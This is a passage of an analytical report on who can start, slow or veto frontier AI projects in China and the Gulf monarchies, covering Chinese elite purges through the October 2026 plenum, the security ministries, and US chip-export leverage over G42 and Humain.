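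The bureaucracy debated the idea through late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that agencies competed over which would own the new body. The government settled on an association of existing institutions, CnAISDA, which debuted publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about three months after the meeting that had prompted the effort. Sheehan regards it as a first attempt at a safety institute, quite different in design and mandate from the British and American ones.

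The association and its launch are publicly documented, but the evidence that agencies competed comes from what people told Sheehan. If those accounts are accurate, the case is a good example of fragmented authoritarianism. The advisers got the leadership's attention, several agencies competed, and an association let each institution keep its existing role. But Sheehan doesn't claim that the rivalry produced this design. The government may instead have wanted something to show in Paris that would not restrict its companies.

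This kind of bargaining probably delays safety measures more than it delays AI projects. A new regulator needs several ministries to agree on its powers and budget, whereas a privately funded training run doesn't need their agreement. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied dams and mines, which needed land, steel and state funds from many offices. A large data centre still needs outside cooperation because it has to be connected to the grid, but an algorithm doesn't.

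### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020, Chinese regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. Ten days earlier, Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, had criticised the country's financial regulators in a public speech. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and began the investigation of DiDi. State bodies took board seats in some technology companies, and the government nearly destroyed the for-profit tutoring industry.

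These actions are public and confirmed, but the motives behind them are less clear. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi Jinping personally stopped the Ant listing after Ma's speech angered him. Regulators also had an ordinary reason to worry about a lender that had grown very fast. Either way, the episode shows how vulnerable a founder is to the state. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months and gave up control of Ant in 2023, while the company kept operating without him.

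China's leaders eased the crackdown in late 2022, apparently because they needed the companies again. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels confident and loosen it when it feels behind. The economy had grown by 8.4% in 2021, and many in the party thought China had largely caught up in AI. After growth fell to 3.1% and ChatGPT appeared, founders gained influence without having refused anything.

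By early 2025, DeepSeek's success had brought leading AI developers into high-level party meetings, where they could put their views to influential officials. According to Singer and Sheehan, many Chinese companies used to have wide latitude to set their own frontier AI safety policies, but this attention may now make them hesitate to depart from what the party seems to expect. A founder who wanted to delay a model for safety reasons might find that harder at a national champion than at an obscure start-up.

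### Reported controls on travel and chips

Beijing has also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan say this is to stop them from accidentally sharing strategically sensitive information. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports. Together, these reports suggest that officials believe the state must guard what researchers know. But the evidence consists of press reports about private instructions, and outsiders don't know how many people the instructions cover or what happens to those who ignore them.

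Only part of the pressure on companies over Nvidia chips has been officially confirmed. On July 31, 2025, the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. If these reports are right, the regulator can influence a project at the start, when a developer is acquiring chips, as well as just before deployment. Officials seem to have used this influence to help Chinese chipmakers, and nothing suggests that they wanted to limit AI development.

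In one reported case, Chinese officials had to give way over a company's choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that DeepSeek's engineers could not complete a training run on them even with Huawei's help. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The engineers did not have to refuse an instruction, because they could report that training on Huawei's chips had failed.

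### Can the technical elite refuse?

The technical elite of a frontier AI project are the scientists, engineers and founders it cannot go ahead without. They can start projects. DeepSeek's founders did so with money from a hedge fund, and the four scientists of 1986 started a state programme with a letter. No scientist or founder in these cases stopped a project that the top leader clearly wanted, but they could slow one down, as the critics of the dam did, or change its details.

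The ruler can usually replace one of them, as the Ant case shows. Replacing a whole group is much harder, and the party has learned this. It purged 167 scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the political campaign of 1957. Four years later, with Soviet help gone and the bomb unfinished, it ordered officials to trust scientists and leave them five days of the six-day working week for research. The scientists got better conditions because the state needed them, and they kept those conditions only while the leadership believed it needed them. Many of them suffered badly in the Cultural Revolution a few years later.

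The withdrawal of Soviet experts in 1960 is the closest case to much of a project's technical staff leaving at once. The Soviet government ordered it, but the effect on the Chinese programme was similar to that of a strike. Chen Yi admitted to the Japanese journalists that it had seriously delayed the bomb. Shen and Xia conclude that it came far too late to stop the bomb, because the Soviets had already helped China build a nuclear industry. A mass refusal by AI researchers might follow the same pattern, doing the most damage if it came before they had trained others or published their methods. Chinese companies publish a great deal.

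These cases support the view that the technical elite can propose, persuade and slow things down, and that the state needs them to build. Whether they could safely refuse depended on what they objected to and when. The officials who wanted to pause the bomb argued their case inside the system and apparently were not punished. Sakharov kept his job as long as he objected in private. The engineers who criticised the dam in 1958 went to prison, but by the late 1980s experts could recommend delaying it.

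Andrew Yao signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, an act of public dissent that seems to have done him little harm. Sheehan, writing after the May 2026 summit, still counts him among the people with a significant role in Chinese AI testing and policy. The leadership has never publicly committed to building superintelligence, so Yao was not contradicting it. Signing the same text after Xi had announced such a project would be much riskier.

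Researchers who don't want to confront anyone can emigrate, provided they can still travel. They take their skill with them and need nobody's permission to stop working on a project. This does little for safety if they then join an American company building the same thing. The reported travel limits don't show that officials fear resignations, since the stated worry is leaks.

Others can stay but do less, for example by choosing a harmless research topic, turning down a promotion, or estimating that a dangerous experiment will take two years when it could take one. Managers find this difficult to detect, and outsiders can't tell how common it is, because frontier research often fails even when researchers do their best. It has little effect unless many people do it, since a company can move the chips to a more willing team. Researchers who hide their reluctance will also have trouble finding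 out who else shares it.

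## What purges show about the army and security services in China

When Xi Jinping removes a general or a minister, the party eventually publishes the name, whereas a researcher's quiet reluctance leaves no public record. These removals are good evidence on one of the four questions, whether the ruler can replace someone who refuses. But they are poor evidence that anyone did refuse, because the party attributes nearly every case to corruption or disloyalty and gives few details. It is also hard to tell why other officials keep their posts, since Xi may have kept them because they are harmless or because removing them would be dangerous.

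### The Fifth Plenum of October 2026

The Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who rank just below the Politburo, met in Beijing from October 26 to 29, 2026. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) says 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, 279 people in total. The party had named 376 in 2022, so 97 were absent. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics, put the attendance rate at 74%, the lowest since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). A year earlier, 315 had attended, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*.

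Purges explain only part of the 97 absences. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, and the October 2025 plenum had confirmed 14, which together account for at most 47. Some members had been purged in earlier years. Others may have died, been ill, or come under an unannounced investigation.

The most senior people on the new list were Zhang Youxia, the army's highest-ranking officer until January, and Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang. The party had already ousted He Weidong, another top general, in 2025. That makes three sitting Politburo members ousted in this five-year term, the most since 1980, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. Analysts expect Xi to extend his rule at the next party congress, in the second half of 2027.

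Several of the expelled officials had run China's weapons industry. World Journal's *5中全會「大清洗」34人 除黨籍數創文革來新高 胡春華露面* names former heads of the state nuclear, missile and shipbuilding companies, along with Zhao Xiaozhe, a deputy head of the army's science and technology commission. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* adds Lei Fanpei, who helped run the party office for sharing technology between civilian industry and the army. The Tribune took its account from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party, but Lei's name is also on the official list.

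Jin Zhuanglong is the expelled official closest to civilian AI. He led the industry ministry, which co-signs the regulator's AI rules, until the party suddenly removed him in February 2025. Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务* notes that the authorities have not disclosed what he did. Nothing connects his fall with AI, but his case shows that the leadership can replace the head of a ministry with a role in AI regulation.

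The purges went deepest in the army. In 2022, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had Xi and six generals. It was down to four people by October 2025, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had led the army's anti-corruption investigations. The Fifth Plenum raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but left the commission's other five seats empty. His was the first promotion of this kind between congresses since 1994, according to Thomas in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*.

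CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a collection of essays from a Washington think tank, counts 101 senior officers below the commission who have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022. Taylor Fravel, one of the contributors, estimates that the army has about 176 top positions and that the purges have affected 52% of them. Rebuilding will take years, because officers usually spend three to five years in each grade before promotion.

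### Has Xi run out of people who can refuse?

One view is that Xi has reduced his winning coalition to people who cannot refuse him anything. *Late Stalinism in Beijing* (Johnson 2026) argues that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the last remnant of military authority that did not depend entirely on Xi, and that command now "begins and ends with Xi personally". The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) similarly describes the commission as an extension of his will. If this is right, Xi has fewer people to compensate for unpopular decisions. The ruler in the earlier example spent 180 to keep ten supporters who feared an AI project, but would spend only 36 to keep two.

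An empty seat shrinks the coalition only if Xi can do without the support of whoever would have filled it. In the Central Committee, Xi has filled some of the empty seats, since the Fifth Plenum promoted ten alternates to full membership. The evidence that the coalition has shrunk is stronger for the military commission, which has worked with two members since January.

Other writers take the purges as a sign that Xi still fears people who could resist him. He would have less reason to keep purging if nobody could, and he has now removed officers he promoted himself. According to an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Zhang Youxia fought off a rival group of generals, reportedly by presenting evidence of their crimes. Xi dropped the rivals, who had been his loyalists. He then dropped Zhang, because a subordinate strong enough to destroy another also threatens the ruler.

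Xi has publicly complained about disloyalty. The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026) describes a speech earlier that year in which he attacked officials who loudly proclaim their loyalty while quietly defying orders. Such officials can weaken or delay what Xi wants, but this falls short of a veto because he can dismiss them once somebody notices.

### Why a ruler might choose weak supporters

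Political scientist Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) offers another explanation, based largely on Mao's last years. Shih was collecting biographies of the Chinese elite when he noticed that one group of generals had escaped the purges of the Cultural Revolution, according to UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*.

In *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (China Leadership Monitor, 2022), Shih says that everyone in a one-party state claims to be on the dictator's side, and that the dictator cannot tell how much power each of them has until they fight him, when it is too late. He can promote people who have been loyal so far, but a loyal lieutenant with enough followers may still turn on him. The safer choice, Shih says, is to appoint people who are too weak to try, such as junior officials with few connections or senior officials who have made a grave mistake that the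 leader can bring up whenever he likes.

In the 1950s, Mao governed with party leaders who had run guerrilla bases before 1949 and could each count on a large network of former subordinates. He controlled them by setting them against one another. After the failure of the Great Leap Forward turned many of them against his policies, he purged them wholesale. Once his deputy Lin Biao fell in 1971, the Politburo consisted of very junior radicals, a few veterans with little formal power, and men from an army whose leader had broken with Mao in the 1930s. Shih argues that nobody in this group could challenge Mao, even as his health and mind declined.

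The earlier example of the ruling group shows why this works. Four members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 have 22 between them, enough to defeat a leader with 20 if they can trust each other. If he replaces the strongest with a man whose power is 1, they have only 13. They can no longer remove him even if they all cooperate, so they also lose the veto they would have had over an AI project by acting together.

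Weak supporters can harm the leader, and they harm the country more. Shih expects them to do whatever the leader wants, however badly it turns out, and to do little to strengthen the regime's institutions. They would be equally unlikely to object whether Xi pursued a dangerous AI project or halted one.

At the time of the interview, Shih wasn't sure Xi was following Mao's method. Cai Qi, Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang had all been Xi's secretaries, and Shih thought Xi had promoted them because he trusted them. Of the seven members of the Standing Committee, only Wang Huning, who had spent most of his career as a policy thinker, clearly fitted the description of a weak official. Shih thought Xi might turn to weaker people if his followers began fighting among themselves. If the feud described in the Journal of Democracy happened, it would fit that forecast.

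The latest personnel changes give mixed support to Shih's explanation. Zhang Shengmin has no background in commanding troops, which would make it harder for him to lead them against Xi. But he comes from the one part of the army's supervisory system that the purges have spared, and this gives him influence over other officers' careers. Zhong Shaojun fits the explanation less well. He became Xi's secretary in 2002, followed him to Shanghai and Beijing, and later ran the military commission's general office, according to Lianhe Zaobao. He seemed to be the kind of dependent supporter a ruler would want to keep, yet the party expelled him in 2026. He may have been corrupt, or his control over access to Xi may have made him more powerful than he looked.

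### Testing the explanations

Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the careers of 43 officers who fell between 2023 and December 2025. Most had no link to either He Weidong or Miao Hua, the supposed leaders of a network of commanders tied to Fujian, the province where Xi spent much of his early career. Eighteen had some career connection to He and ten to Miao, and only four had served in the army unit from which the network was said to come. These findings are a partial test of the view, held by analysts quoted in CNA's *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'*, that the 2025 expulsions marked the end of that network.

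Fear of Zhang Youxia doesn't explain most of the cases either, because few of the 43 had notable ties to him. Wuthnow thinks a wish to consolidate power best explains Zhang's own fall. Once He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu Zhenli were the only people on the commission with experience running operations, and Zhang, the son of a revolutionary hero, might have looked like an unacceptable threat.

Wuthnow prefers a more ordinary explanation for the other cases, that Xi wanted an army ready to fight by its centenary in 2027 and kept finding corruption that stood in the way. The timing supports this explanation. Before June 2024, when Xi told senior officers to widen the anti-corruption campaign, 13 of the 15 officers purged came from the missile force or weapons procurement. After that, 21 of 25 came from other parts of the army. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Straits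 Times, likewise sees the purges as "less about purging elite rivals" and more about building a disciplined system that will outlast the current leaders.

Career records can miss a friendship or a conspiracy, as Wuthnow acknowledges, and his list ends before the expulsions of 2026. The explanations lead to different predictions, but they also overlap. A ruler who fears strong generals may replace them with weak ones and end up with nobody who can refuse him.

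| Explanation | Further purges | New appointees | If senior officials object to a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody left can refuse Xi | Fewer, mostly for ordinary misconduct | May include strong figures, since none can threaten him | He goes ahead |
| Xi still fears resistance | Continue, and reach people he recently promoted | Important posts stay empty or temporary | He sometimes gives way, or purges them first |
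| Xi prefers weak supporters | Fall on people with large networks | Junior, poorly connected or compromised | They rarely object |
| Xi wants a clean, capable army | Fall on corrupt or failing units | Competent professionals | He may listen to technical advice |

The five empty seats on the military commission do not yet show which of these explanations is right, because Xi may simply be waiting for the congress to fill them. The 2027 appointments will be more informative. If he chooses commanders with large followings of their own, Shih's explanation will look weak. If Zhang Shengmin is removed soon after purging everyone else, the explanation based on fear will look stronger. A documented case of Xi backing down after senior officers objected would count against the view that nobody can refuse him, but Wuthnow reports none.

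Xi removed most of the army's high command over three years, including men he had known for decades, and no group visibly stopped him. How easily he did this matters more than why for judging who can refuse, so Johnson is probably right about open refusal by generals. It is too early to tell whether Xi will build a coalition of the weak.

### Is China now a personalist regime?

Xi appears to rule the army as a personalist dictator would, since he controls its appointments and nobody restrains him. Wuthnow finds that the military commission no longer works as a place for Xi to get military advice and settle disputes.

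The party is harder to judge. It holds its meetings on schedule, promotes alternates under its own constitution, and puts expulsions before the Central Committee. If Osman is right, Xi is even strengthening these institutions. But the committee only confirmed penalties that the Politburo had already imposed. The communique says its members agreed unanimously that the leadership had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military". Some members may have argued in private, but the committee has lost a quarter of its members, shows no public disagreement, and gives no sign of restraining anyone.

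On this evidence, China in late 2026 is closer to a personalist regime than to one whose elite can hold the leader to account. In Weeks's terms, Xi looks more like a boss than the head of a machine, so the findings on personalist regimes and nuclear weapons are cause for concern. The technical failures of some personalist weapons programmes are a poorer guide to China, because companies do much of its AI development and the purges have mostly hit soldiers and officials.

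Xi can dismiss people, but he may not know what they are doing. Corruption spread through the army again after his first round of purges, from 2012 to 2015, and this time many of the culprits were officers he had promoted. Wuthnow concludes that even Xi has reached a limit in controlling the military bureaucracy. The army investigates its own corruption, and Xi hasn't brought in civilian auditors or the Ministry of State Security to check it.

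### What the army wants from AI

The clearest recent statement of the army's interest in AI comes from a Politburo study session on July 30, 2026, where Sun Zheng of the military commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture. Xi then called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for gradually building an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He said modernisation should be judged by whether it made the army better at fighting. He also wanted closer supervision of major projects, which suggests that he doesn't trust officers to spend the money well.

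The fuller Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), reports that Xi asked for clearer working arrangements between the army and civilian bodies and told ministries and local governments to give strong support to defence. Local officials could read this as a reason to help the army obtain civilian technology. But the account mentions no AI company or laboratory, and these instructions cover defence work in general. They are evidence that the leadership wants the army to draw on civilian resources, but only weak evidence that any particular laboratory works for the army.

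The army could probably afford a frontier AI project. China's defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion, according to *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026), a report on the session by the Russian defence publication ЦАМТО. That is more than 2,600 times what Z.ai earned in 2025. But money wouldn't solve the shortage of advanced chips, and neither Xinhua account mentions a plan for the army to train its own frontier model. The army would most likely take part in such a project as a customer, with Xi's support if it needed chips or engineers that a company would rather use elsewhere.

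Sheehan leaves the army out of his list of the bodies that matter for Chinese AI policy, which suggests that the army has no regular part in regulating civilian models. The omission is little evidence about the army's own use of AI, because he compiled the list to help American officials choose whom to talk to.

### State security and public security

China's two security ministries do appear on Sheehan's list, each with a narrow role. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities. Sheehan doesn't say which models it tests or whether it can block one. If its testers find that a model is very good at breaking into computer systems, they could ask the internet regulator to delay the release. The ministry might also want to use that ability in its own work, so its officials could support limits on public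 access while encouraging the company to continue development.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles the law enforcement side of AI regulation. Its officers could investigate a company that ignored an order to stop, and the company would have little chance of resisting. But they can use that power only after someone else has issued a rule or an order.

Personnel records contain less evidence about these ministries than about the army. Neither Lianhe Zaobao nor World Journal identifies anyone on the October list as the head of either ministry. In 2022 Shih argued that no official could stand up to Xi, citing Xi's purges in the security services as well as the army. Since then the party has expelled a commander and a political commissar of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the military commission. Xi could probably replace either minister too,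 but he may prefer not to do it often because he relies on their ministries to watch everyone else.

The table applies the four questions to a frontier AI project run by a private company. The answers are judgements.

| Body | Can it start such a project? | Can it stop one? | Can Xi replace its leaders? | Does the project need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Possibly, by funding a company with Xi's support | It can decline to use the model, but has no known power over training | Yes, as the purges show | Only for military use |
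| Ministry of State Security | Perhaps, for intelligence work | Its test results might delay a release | Probably | Not for training, possibly for release |
| Ministry of Public Security | Not its role | Yes, when enforcing someone else's order | Probably | No |

### Military use and frontier development

A general who distrusts an AI system may be able to keep it out of his own units. But even a firm veto over military use wouldn't stop the company from selling the model to hospitals and banks and training a more capable successor. If the company itself stopped training, however, the army wouldn't get the successor either, even if every general wanted it.

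The army's best-known refusal came in the spring of 1989, when senior generals and serving commanders at first opposed using troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership could not carry out that order without soldiers. John Culver, writing in the CSIS collection, describes weeks of resistance, which delayed the crackdown but didn't prevent it. The army moved on Tiananmen Square on the night of June 3. Over the next three years, the leadership replaced six of the seven regional commanders. Yet many of the officers who rose after 1992 belonged to the factions that had opposed sending in the army, so refusing did not permanently bar those factions from promotion.

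Culver thinks Xi's purges make military resistance like that of 1989 less likely in a future crisis. Even if it happened again, it would have little effect on a frontier AI project, because a company can train a model without soldiers. The commanders had influence in 1989 because the leadership needed them to act, and engineers are in a similar position in an AI project.

Officers may now hesitate to use even their veto over military AI. Thomas Christensen, another CSIS contributor, suggests that Xi may have removed some top generals because they doubted that the army could meet its 2027 goals. If so, their successors have a strong reason to pass on only good news. But according to Wuthnow, inspectors also punish officers who fake training results. An officer could therefore get into trouble for reporting that an AI weapon doesn't work, or for pretending that it does. If he isn't sure which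 his superiors would punish more, his safest course may be to test it as little as possible.

The army could matter more to an international halt than it does to a commercial project. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to account for large collections of chips, some of which the army may own. A purged and frightened high command is unlikely to talk Xi out of signing. But officers who hid corruption from him for years might also be able to hide a computing centre, and he would have to rely on the army's own inspectors to find it.

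## Who decides on AI in the Gulf monarchies

Under selectorate theory, a monarch's supporters should be expensive and hard to replace, because few relatives and notables have a say in choosing the ruler. A prince who disliked an AI project should therefore be harder to ignore than a Chinese official with the same doubts. This no longer holds in Saudi Arabia, where Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has broken the other princes' power to object. In Abu Dhabi, the president's brother runs most of the AI effort, and outsiders can't tell whether he could refuse the president anything. Both states also need chips that American officials can withhold.

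### Ruling through relatives

The political scientist Michael Herb gave the best-known account of these families in *All in the Family* (1999). In what he calls a dynastic monarchy, the ruler's relatives hold the main offices of state and govern as a group. Herb argues that the Gulf monarchies survived because they were ruled this way, and that the monarchies of Egypt, Iraq and Libya fell because their kings shared much less power with their families.

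The family stays together because relatives who lose a contest for the throne still benefit. According to AGSI (2017), a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, relatives eventually line up behind the strongest contender, who compensates his rivals with money and government posts. Relatives who command troops or police can also remove a ruler. Senior Saudi princes made King Saud give up the throne to his half-brother Faisal in 1964. Two years later, Abu Dhabi's ruling family, with British help, replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the father of the current president.

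This bargain has weakened. Ruling families have grown faster than the number of posts, and AGSI finds that technocrats or loyalists increasingly run the less sensitive ministries and even some of the most sensitive ones. Some rulers have also narrowed the succession. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2017 that Bahrain had moved towards passing the throne from father to son. It called this dangerous by Herb's reasoning, because whole branches of the family lose any hope of ruling. In the short run, both changes reduce relatives' influence, because the ruler has fewer princes to satisfy and can give ministries to commoners, who could never take the throne.

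### Two brothers in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates. Its president, Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules Abu Dhabi, which has most of the oil and the largest state funds. His brother Tahnoon is the national security adviser and controls G42, the country's main AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

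Tahnoon took on most of his other AI posts within about a year. In 2023, he became chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's biggest sovereign fund. In January 2024, the president created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to set Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research and investment, and made Tahnoon its head. That March, the emirate launched MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund, with Tahnoon as chairman and G42 as a founding partner. He could then judge a project's security risks, set the policy that governed it, fund it and have his own company build it.

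Herb's account still fits Abu Dhabi fairly well, since the president gave these posts to a brother rather than a hired manager. But he also created the council and chose its chairman, and he could presumably choose another. Dismissing a brother who has run the country's security and knows its foreign partners would probably do him more harm than dismissing a technocrat. The brothers have not disagreed about AI in public, so Tahnoon may be giving his assent freely or simply obeying.

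UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Khaled bin Mohamed, attended the signing of a partnership between OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company on November 2, 2026, and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His attendance shows that the ruling family approves of the partnership, but not who decided on it.

### What the 2017 detentions changed in Riyadh

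Before 2015, a Saudi prince could often hold up a decision. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) describes an informal group of a dozen or more princes, many of them old and ill, who made the most important decisions slowly and by consensus. Several ran ministries that they hoped to pass to their sons. If one had objected to an expensive data centre, the others would have had to bargain with him.

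Mohammed bin Salman ended this system in about three years. After his father, Salman, became king in 2015, he took over the defence ministry and a new council that supervises the economic ministries. In June 2017, his men reportedly held the crown prince, Mohammed bin Nayef, overnight without his medication until he agreed to resign. That November, Mohammed bin Salman removed Prince Mitab bin Abdullah, who commanded the National Guard, and detained about a dozen princes and 200 businessmen, officials and officers at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. He released them only after they handed over money and property, which he later valued at around $100 billion.

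Mohammed bin Salman's takeover of the National Guard affected the royal family's power to object more than the money did, though the money got most of the attention. The Guard was the last armed force outside his control, and Steinberg finds that no rival prince has since had a power base from which to stage a coup. In Svolik's terms, Saudi Arabia went from a contested dictatorship to an established one.

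The arrests of March 2020 made objecting riskier still. Mohammed bin Salman detained his cousin again, along with Prince Ahmed, the king's brother, whom some leading relatives had reportedly wanted as crown prince. Accounts differ on whether the two men were planning a coup or had only criticised him within the family. If they had only criticised him, a prince can't safely complain even in private. Either way, Mohammed bin Salman's supporters need a challenger to back if they are to desert him, and the most plausible one has not appeared in public since the arrests.

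According to Steinberg, the people around the crown prince now depend entirely on his favour. In spring 2015 the crown prince took control of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main sovereign fund, and of the oil company Aramco, and installed loyal followers at both. He and a few close associates now have exclusive control over the PIF, whose director, Yasir al-Rumayyan, is also his private banker. Experienced men can also be replaced. Khalid al-Falih, a former head of Aramco, lost the energy ministry in 2019 and returned as investment minister the next year.

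Humain, the national AI company, belongs to the same structure. The PIF launched it in May 2025 with Mohammed bin Salman as chairman, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). On November 1, 2026, Aramco acquired 49% of it and the PIF kept 51%. The crown prince also controls Aramco, so it is unlikely to restrain Humain as a second large shareholder normally might. A state infrastructure fund then agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million for chips and power, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports. The fund is also unlikely to refuse Humain's chairman.

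The theory predicted that monarchs would have expensive supporters, which was roughly true in Saudi Arabia until 2015. The crown prince then replaced princes who had soldiers and a claim to the throne with managers who have neither. Although the country is still a monarchy, his coalition now looks more like the one in the invented party state, where supporters are cheap and easy to replace.

### How Stargate UAE got its chips

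Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The Emirati side of the project met little visible resistance. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, but the state companies that plan power stations and the grid also plan much of the demand. Two of them are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. The ruler of Abu Dhabi can settle a dispute over electricity between companies that answer to him, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection.

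The chips took much longer. Emirati officials led by Tahnoon began pressing for them in the last two years of Joe Biden's presidency, when American officials feared the technology would reach China. G42 gave up its stake in ByteDance and its Huawei equipment in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. The UAE also reportedly removed Chinese staff. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and took a seat on its board.

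Microsoft's influence over G42 went beyond the board. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit, Core42, says that the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced its security arrangements, which guard against physical diversion of chips and unauthorised access to the systems (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

President Trump announced the campus with the Emirati government during a visit in May 2025, but the chips needed a separate licence. Six months later, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting rules. Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) puts the sales at about $1 billion. The first shipment did not arrive until May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington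 said, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

In July 2026, the department replaced case-by-case licences for G42 and Core42 with a temporary exemption. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the two companies to buy chips without a licence until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. The commerce secretary decides on applications after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

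Nobody has explained what becoming an American company involves. It could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale. Political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring (quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026).

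The deadline applies to these two companies in particular. Eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can bring chips into the UAE indefinitely without a licence. So can Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies. If G42 lost its status, American firms could still run large numbers of chips in Abu Dhabi. The deadline therefore mainly gives American officials a say over who controls the chips in the UAE.

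Builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement, according to an executive at Khazna, the company constructing the site. As of October, the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. War has changed the plans for the rest. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. Reuters reported in September that the government was reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so Iran, whose agreement nobody sought, may have made the campus less useful for training frontier models.

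### Is Washington's veto stronger than the family's?

American assent clearly matters for decisions about chips. American reluctance delayed the Emirati project for years and changed G42's suppliers, its staff and perhaps its future owners. No opposition from within the Saudi or Emirati ruling family is known to have had a comparable effect since 2017. Mohammed bin Salman can detain relatives who object, but he has no such power over the American officials who control chip exports.

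Neither state can easily buy chips elsewhere. No rival yet matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and exports from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals, as EnterpriseAM points out. Saudi Arabia is more exposed than the UAE because Humain holds an ordinary licence that American officials can revoke. In late 2025, Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Its first approval covered less than a tenth of that number.

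The Emiratis worked hard to win over American officials. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Democrats call the World Liberty deal a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and fought on the American side against Iran. An American official told reporters that the war had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally. The World Liberty deal's effect on the chip decision is unproven, but a veto holder is easier to satisfy when it wants investment and military help.

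American officials have also used the veto narrowly, to keep chips away from China and sell American technology. None of their published conditions concerns how capable a model G42 or OpenAI may train. If they refused a new licence, G42 could presumably keep running the chips already delivered. The licence gives American officials strong leverage to support a halt to superintelligence, but they have so far shown no wish to use it that way.

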